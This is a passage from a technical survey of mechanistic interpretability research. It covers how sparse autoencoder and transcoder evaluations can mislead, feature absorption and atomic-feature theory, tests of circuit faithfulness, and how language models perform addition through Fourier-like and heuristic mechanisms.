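| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For interpretability, measured by the usual automatic test of labels, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the best restricted one 0.87.

The best restricted scores for probing (0.69) and editing (0.73) come from different dictionaries, and no single restricted dictionary matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the ordinary SAEs had significantly better explained variance every time, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Ordinary training therefore helps, but much less than one would hope if these tests measured whether the latents are right.

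A bad dictionary could do well. With 73,728 latents to choose from, at least one will probably correlate with sentiment by luck. The editing test uses a learned selection of latents and can swap many at once, so a dictionary can do well on it even if no single latent means anything.

The soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a good deal, so it may not count as random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its start and still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But this learning explains only part of the result. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves a component of at most 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

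The interpretability scores need more careful interpretation because a label describes only when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and in two of the three restricted dictionaries it was still trained, so a latent could detect a real concept and still write in a useless direction. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

These results undermine the tests, because a dictionary can score well on them without having the right directions. They are not evidence that an ordinary SAE has the wrong directions, since a correct dictionary would score well too. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method itself.

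### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability scores have been part of the case for SAEs from early on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE latents consistently outscored the baselines, even on randomly chosen text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

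In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance. So a high score requires a consistent relationship between words and activations, but it doesn't require the network to have learned anything. A random network still gives each word roughly its own direction, and a latent that fires on one word is very easy to label.

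Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the dictionaries in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in a shuffled one-layer transformer, where little beyond single-token latents made sense. SAEs do pick up something that training puts into the network, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

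### Latents that never fire

Comparing directions tests what a latent writes but not when it fires, which its encoder determines. Bal checked both in a toy model of superposition that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on it, found the latent closest to each feature, and presented each feature by itself 500 times. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 closest latents (77%) never fired, compared with 2 (9%) in the good one.

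The 77% is a share of all the closest matches, although Bal presents it as a share of the features that pass a standard test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed. A more tightly controlled rerun is a better guide. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed and 3 of their latents (17%) never fired. In the good one, all 22 passed and 2 of their latents never fired. The five latents that never fired had cosine similarities of 0.986 to 0.9998 to their features, so they were not borderline matches.

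The cause was that two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. In the good SAE, features 1 and 8 did this, and one latent lay along their shared line. The latent fires for feature 1, which gives the encoder a positive value, but not for feature 8, which gives it a negative value that the ReLU turns into zero. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted the latent as a near-perfect match for both features. Better training can't fix this, because it only aligns the latent more closely with the shared line.

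Bal could still use the silent latent for steering. Forcing it to a negative value made feature 8 appear in the output, with very little effect on other features. A latent can therefore be useful for changing a feature even when it doesn't help detect that feature.

I think some of this comes from the audit's method rather than the dictionary. Keeping the sign would have given a similarity of about −1, which would have ruled out the match. The audit also tested only the closest latent, so it could have missed another one that pointed the opposite way and did fire for feature 8.

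 Korznikov and colleagues kept the sign in their recovery test, so their results don't have this problem.

Bal also tried the audit with 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5. One of those 7 latents never fired, but the sample is too small to give a rate. One latent was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

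### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm if researchers can find all the pieces. Absorption is worse, because a general latent fails to activate on particular examples for no apparent reason.

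Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with only four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one feature occur only alongside another, as "dog" implies "animal". The latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the latent for the specific feature represented both features' directions.

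The L1 penalty is lower when one latent merges the two features. If both features have a strength of 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent that points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore leads to the wrong answer even though there is plenty of room and no superposition.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent fires on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's is, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed the "starts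 with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption could mislead anyone who reads a circuit made of latents, because the circuit might contain a latent labelled "short" without showing that this latent also carries the word's first letter.

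Dictionaries also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data from different random starts, and counted two latents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7. They found matches for 92% of latents in dictionaries of 512, 87% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54% in dictionaries of 32,768. Nearly half of the latents in the largest dictionaries therefore had no match, which seems odd if SAEs discover features that are really there.

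### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that this is what we should expect if the features are real but the dictionaries are too small. They assume that a network's representation of an input *x* is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features:

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*)

The columns of *A* are the features' directions, and *z*(*x*) lists their strengths, at most *K* of which are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sparse lists never give the same sum. Several theorems follow from these assumptions, with computer-checked proofs.

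By one theorem, the atomic dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs include enough different combinations. No other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than *K* features, and any exact dictionary with fewer entries needs at least 2*K* features for some inputs. As a loose analogy, a language with a word for "wet dog" but none for "dog" would save a word, but its speakers would need a clumsy correction to describe a dry dog.

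Real dictionaries are neither exact nor large enough, and the recovery principle covers this case. Let *p* be the share of inputs in which a feature is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features except the *m* commonest. A good dictionary with *m* latents recovers every feature for which

*p* ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. For example, if *C* were 10 and the shares of the left-out features added up to 2%, the dictionary would recover every feature that is active in at least 20% of inputs. As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. Another theorem extends the principle to families in which a specific feature always occurs with a general one.

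The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common latents of smaller ones, that dictionaries trained on different texts share latents, and that general latents lost to splitting eventually reappear. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

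About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of latents matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually almost none did.

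They also found general latents that disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on three groups of such words:

| Latents in dictionary | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing latents to molecules. A small dictionary has one latent for the whole family. A medium one has latents that each combine "starts with a" with a particular second letter, so none fires for the whole family. A large one has separate latents for the general feature and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may be the main cause.

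The same idea could explain some polysemantic latents. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

### How far the defence goes

The match between dictionaries trained from different random starts eases one worry raised by the soft-frozen dictionaries, that latents may barely move from where they start. If latents stayed that close to their random starts, those that had learned the same thing in two dictionaries would typically have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well short of 0.7. The 87% of latents that matched in the 4,096-latent dictionaries must therefore have moved a long way towards something that both runs found, and this agreement is better evidence than a high interpretability score.

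But this persistence is not conclusive evidence about the network. A latent for a common word would presumably also persist in dictionaries for a random network, because the regularity is in the text. A similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose match, an angle of about 45 degrees. Persistence was also lower in some other comparisons, at 39–49% for dictionaries of 32,768 latents and 59–64% for those of 4,096 when they could use more latents per text.

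If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls in proportion to 1/*i*², the number of features the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096, that is around 64, up to a constant factor, though simulations recovered far more. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible, which training may not achieve. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the true features could have reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of the SAEs got stuck at about 70% with the wrong features.

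Finally, an embedding model's single vector for a text may be organized quite differently from a language model's residual stream, which changes at every token and layer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, their claim that larger dictionaries will fix splitting and absorption remains a prediction for the models studied with circuit tracing.

### When a shovel is yellow

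Even a dictionary with the right directions is hard to use if its latents fire unpredictably. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this. If latents represent separate concepts, the latents that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should keep firing in "This is a yellow shovel", with a few more for "yellow". The researchers tried 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents switched off, and the share grew with each added adjective. On artificial data, however, sufficiently large SAEs combined features as expected.

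Absorption could cause some of this, if "yellow shovel" activated a more specific latent. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in a similar way. Another partial explanation may be that an SAE covers only one layer. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network's processing of the same phrase. Most of these were close to zero at the noun when they switched off, not strongly negative, so nothing seems to have actively suppressed them. The network may also represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, in which case the SAE would be right to lose the latents.

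These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' findings, because a direction can recur in every dictionary while the latent that uses it fails to fire on some relevant inputs. Together they suggest that if a latent recurs across random starts and dictionary sizes, and responds to more than a single word, its firing is reasonable evidence that the network represents something like its label. Its failure to fire is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent, since the dictionary may have missed a rare concept, or another latent may have absorbed it. This makes it harder to use a dictionary to check that a model is *not* representing a concept, such as deceiving its user.

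## Do traced circuits match what the network computes?

Even if every latent in an attribution graph matches a real feature, the arrows between them may be wrong. Researchers test circuits mainly by removing parts of the network, and the results depend on which parts they remove and what they replace them with.

### Four tests and a stricter one

A circuit is *sufficient* if the model still does the task after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit does fairly well on this test, keeping 87% of the logit difference. A circuit is *necessary* if ablating it ruins the model's performance.

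A circuit could pass both tests and still omit important parts. Suppose Wang and colleagues had included the name mover heads but not their backups. Removing the name movers from the whole model costs little, but removing them from this smaller circuit would cost nearly all of the logit difference. The test of *completeness* looks for mismatches like this. If *F* measures performance, a circuit *C* in a model *M* is complete when, for every set *K* of the circuit's parts,

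*F*(*C* without *K*) ≈ *F*(*M* without *K*)

A circuit is *minimal* if it has no useless parts. Removing one backup head usually changes nothing, so Wang and colleagues counted a part as useful if removing it has an effect after some other set of parts has been removed. Their circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so researchers can only check a sample.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes down what information each part carries, and an algorithm then replaces each activation with one from another input that agrees on that information. For example, if an activation is supposed to carry only the state that Dallas is in, the algorithm can use the activation from a prompt about Houston, and the answer should still be Austin. Activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant come from random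 prompts. If the model also uses a memorized link from Dallas to Austin that the explanation leaves out, these swaps will break the link and performance will fall. But vague explanations pass easily, because if an explanation says that an activation carries everything about the prompt, the algorithm has nothing to swap.

### What replaces the missing parts

Researchers can set a part's output to zero (zero ablation), replace it with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or, as in patching, replace it with its value on another prompt (resample ablation).

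Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 5. Head A contributes 2 based on the question, and head B contributes 3 whatever the question is. If the proposed circuit contains only head A, zero ablation of everything else leaves a score of 2, so the circuit keeps 40% of the model's performance. Mean ablation replaces head B's output with its average, which is still 3, so the same circuit keeps 100%. The zero-ablation figure is more useful for explaining everything that contributes to the answer, and the mean-ablation figure for explaining how the answer depends on the question.

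Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared zero and mean ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They also allowed for the fact that removing a large piece of any model hurts it. Their measure of necessity compares the circuit with a random set of other parts, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

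If removing random parts reduces accuracy from 100% to 80%, and removing the circuit reduces it to 30%, the necessity is 0.5. The general findings were the same with zero ablation and mean ablation, but some scores changed noticeably. For one set of neuron circuits in a Llama model, average necessity was 0.49 with zero ablation and 0.36 with mean ablation.

### Circuits with known answers

None of these tests compares a circuit with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary model. One solution is to build a model around a known circuit. In 2023 David Lindner and others at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A method for finding circuits should recover the program's steps from those weights. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones and normally give each variable its own dimensions,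 so a method that can't handle superposition could still do well on them.

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and others published in 2024, is more realistic because its small transformers learn their weights in training, though the training forces them to use a chosen circuit. The researchers repeatedly swapped activations between inputs and penalized the network whenever its output differed from what the circuit would output.

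The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Aaron Mueller and others in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. It compares methods on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and scores their circuits at many sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold. Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep both did well. But for most of these models the correct circuit is unknown, so a high score only means that a circuit behaves like the model.

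A third option is to apply a new method to a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by hand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. Conmy and colleagues had used the same task to test ACDC, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had examined the circuit with ordinary transcoders.

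Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents and made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The team then measured how the most influential latents affected the score of every possible answer, for starting years from 1700 to 1799. Many latents did favour later years, and the graph correctly showed information flowing from the "11" to the end of the prompt. But the details differed from the known mechanism:

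- One of the most influential latents promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 90.
- Another affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11.
- A fairly influential latent favoured small numbers, which is the wrong way round.
- Others promoted multiples of five, or even numbers after odd ones. The latent for even numbers also fired before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

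The narrow latents look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a comparison. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal similar latents for other ranges of years. Together, these could produce the same answers as the neurons in a different way. Some of the mismatch may also come from Goodfire's method. Goodfire measured each latent's effect on the output in isolation, and it chose the latents using a single prompt, while the earlier team combined results from many.

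### Many explanations of one small network

More than one circuit may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly.

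They then tried to describe every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 combinations of gates fitted each circuit. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs 00, 0.4 for 01, 0.5 for 10 and 1.2 for 11. To treat the neuron as a gate, we have to decide which activations count as 1, and the answer depends on where we draw the line:

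| Activations that count as 1 | Inputs that produce them | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 01, 10, 11 | OR |
| Above 0.45 | 10, 11 | A copy of the first input |
| Above 0.8 | 11 | AND |

The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For two algorithms, they checked whether changing a step had the same effect as patching the corresponding neurons. The effects matched perfectly for both algorithms, with 159 different ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

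When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. A milder case of this problem was the dispute over how networks combine permutations, in which the same ablations seemed to support two different algorithms.

Several circuits can be equally small, so preferring the smallest may not single out one explanation, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activity and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations as long as each makes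 useful predictions.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is very little to test an explanation against. Language models process far more varied inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but they also have far more parts from which to build explanations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

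### Does each task have its own circuit?

Most tests of a circuit concern one task at a time. Li and Subramani also checked whether a model uses the same parts across examples of a task (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others (specificity). They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

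To find circuits, the researchers used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which calculates gradients by modified rules. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the parts that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. *Reuse* is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove another task's circuit.

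| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. When circuits are found with EAP-IG, removing the one for science questions harms performance on addition about as much as removing the one for addition does. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next.

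In the Gemma models, circuit size explains much of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers in total, 26 of which are MLP layers, so a 10% circuit has about 24 parts. EAP-IG ranks the MLP layers so highly that they fill almost the whole circuit whatever the task. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits contain many more heads and overlap less, but the gap is still under 3 points. This is probably because every task depends on some of the same MLP layers, so removing them breaks every task.

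The choice of method affected the circuits even more than the task did. The researchers measured overlap as the number of parts that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and layers had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. In earlier work described in *Certified Circuits* (2026), EAP-IG circuits also changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour.

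Li and Subramani ran a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope latents, which might be expected to do better than neurons because they are supposed to match concepts. The latent circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and roughly a tenth of the size, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. But mean reuse was only 17%, compared with 9% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Dictionaries four times as large did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

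The indirect-object task suggests a reason for the low reuse. Removing the 256 latents in its circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important latents for each example cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from example to example. If so, the model may use the same method for "Mary" and "Frodo" with different latents carrying the names, and a list of individual latents would not show that the method is the same.

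### The right output by a different route

Heads and neurons are parts of the original network, but attribution graphs are built from transcoder latents, and a transcoder could learn to produce an MLP layer's output differently from the layer itself. This problem is less serious for sparse autoencoders, which only describe the activations at one point in the network and don't replace a computation.

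Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It does so with two neurons per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

For −3, the first term is 0 and the second is 3. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer on sparse random inputs. The transcoder found the correct solution, with one latent for each number's positive values and another for its negative values.

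Olah then repeated one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that fires on *p* and outputs *p*:

*p* · ReLU(λ(*p* · *x*) − *b*)

With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the input *p* gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correctly *p*. An input with a single 1 gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the latent stays off. The three ordinary latents that should handle *p* shifted and no longer fired on it.

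The sparsity penalty caused this. The correct solution needs three active latents for *p*, while the memorized one needs only one, so memorizing *p* lowers the total penalty more the more often *p* occurs. In Olah's experiments, latents like this formed when both the repetition and the penalty were strong enough. A graph that includes this latent would wrongly suggest that the model had memorized *p*, when the real layer treats *p* like any other input. Models do memorize some of the many repeated passages in web text, so it would be hard to tell whether the model had memorized a passage or only the transcoder had.

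The two solutions give the same output for *p* but respond differently to small changes. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer's output for the first three numbers becomes (1.1, 1, 1), while the memorizing latent's output becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses, showing how much each output changes with each input. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

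‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians would take too much computation, so the penalty compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions, which is enough on average. In the toy model, this penalty eliminated the memorizing latent, although some of the other latents remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah presents these results as preliminary and mentions two problems. A transcoder might match the Jacobian spuriously by using barely active latents with large weights, which add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable if the model uses superposition. A feature spread over ten neurons would cause small responses related to whatever else those neurons represent, and an explanation of the feature should leave out these responses.

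### How close are real replacement models?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the similarity of the Jacobians in real models. The measure is 1 if the two tables have the same proportions. For the memorizing latent above, it would be about 0.58 over the first three numbers. For a transcoder on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was only about 0.3, and nearly all of this came from latents that each closely copied a single neuron. The other latents together scored about 0.05. If Olah is right about superposition, even a good transcoder would score below 1, but nobody knows how far below. The measure also covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't test how well the transcoder predicts the effects of larger interventions.

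Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model by skipping steps. Suppose a model works out Texas from Dallas in one layer, and Austin from Texas in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder could use a separate latent for each step, or it could have the Dallas latent write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" directly to the later one's. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. If each direction has length 1 and the activations are small, the penalty is 2 units for two latents and √2, or about 1.4, for the single latent. For larger activations, the single latent's penalty approaches half that of the two latents. The penalty therefore favours skipping the intermediate step. The Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku did contain a Texas group, but it also had a direct edge from Dallas to "Austin", and we can't tell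 from the graph alone whether that shortcut exists in Haiku or only in the transcoder.

Some early evidence suggests that traced circuits may not match what the network computes. In two small open models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They suggest that these connections may not reflect the original computation. However, cross-layer transcoders leave less unexplained than ordinary transcoders. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, paths from the prompt through latents accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders. The rest came from error nodes.

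Matching outputs don't show that a replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model matched the original's next token about half the time on fairly hard prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the paper's own tasks, and concludes that transcoder quality cannot explain why a certain circuit was missing. That conclusion is too strong, since a transcoder that had memorized its answers could also match the outputs. A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the later layers will work normally. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), researchers left out a training term that helps transcoder outputs work with the rest of the model. The reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions moved further from the original's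 when transcoders replaced its layers, especially the last few.

A better test is to make the same change in the original model and its replacement and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their local replacement models, whose outputs match the original exactly until someone intervenes. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. The effects matched better in direction than in size, which could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this is because the local model keeps its normalization fixed.

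Researchers tested the links between pairs of latents by ablating the earlier latent in the original model and comparing the effect with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean that the graph put the effects in exactly the right order). So the graphs are a good guide to which links matter, but many individual links will be stronger or weaker than they appear.

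Interventions on the original model avoid part of the problem. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the latents belong to the transcoder, but researchers observe the effects of changing them in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas group with the California group, Haiku answered "Sacramento" using its own MLP layers. That result would be unlikely if the Texas step existed only in the transcoder.

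Researchers should also check that the graph led them to better interventions than a simpler method would have. *DifFRACT* did this for image models, using raters who didn't know which images came from an intervention. In tests that tried to change the colour a model usually gave an object, intervening on latents chosen from the graph succeeded more often than intervening on the target latent alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on the same number of latents chosen because they were active together.

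But an intervention tests only the links it involves, often at unnatural strengths, such as the eightfold activation that made Haiku answer "Beijing". Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers usually test only a few groups of latents. The evidence for the remaining edges depends on how faithfully the transcoder reproduces the network's computation.

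## What do the methods say about the same computation?

Researchers have examined only a few computations in language models in more than one way. The best studied is addition.

### Addition as a sum of waves

The toy networks that added modulo 113 placed numbers on circles and added their angles. Ordinary addition does not wrap around. On a circle of ten steps, 5, 15 and 95 all land on the same point, so the circle can give the last digit of a sum but not its size.

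Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", they calculated how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer. Some layers favoured numbers near 108, and others favoured numbers that share a property with 108, such as being even.

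They then split these scores into waves of different lengths. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates even from odd, and one that repeats every ten picks out a last digit. Long waves give a rough size. To see whether the model needs the waves, they filtered them out of the layers' outputs and measured accuracy, which was 99.7% before filtering:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
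|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also fit this account. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, while without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

When the researchers trained the same network on addition from scratch, it had no strong short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 got 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with the number vectors of a model already trained on text. So the circles found in the toy model were the right thing to look for in language models, but they appear there for a different reason. The toy networks learned them from sums that wrap round, whereas GPT-2 learned them from text before it was trained on sums.

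### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to describe the activation for a number *a* with nine quantities, namely *a* itself and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. (Here four circles share one line.)

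To test the description, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. At the best layer, the real activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34. An activation rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so using nine quantities does not by itself explain the helix's result.

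Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J adds *a* and *b* in three steps. Attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. They identify this process with the clock, the method toy networks use to add by rotation.

However, the researchers could not isolate how the MLPs turn two helices into one, the step that distinguishes the clock from the pizza. Both algorithms start with numbers on circles and end with scores that peak at the right answer, so the evidence is stronger for circular representations than for the clock itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for *a* + *b* had less effect on the answer, and the researchers suspect that this model also uses other methods.

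The description does predict a particular kind of mistake. Suppose the model is adding 36 and 59, and the four circles contribute equally to each candidate's score:

| Candidate | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.00** |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
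| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The number most easily confused with 95 is 85, not 94, because 85 and 95 differ only in their position on the largest circle. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion that seems different about some of the same models. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models one neuron at a time, and plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those results. Others depend on only one of the two numbers, for example firing when the first is even.

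In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Each rule slightly raises the scores of many candidate answers, and together the rules raise the right answer's score the most.

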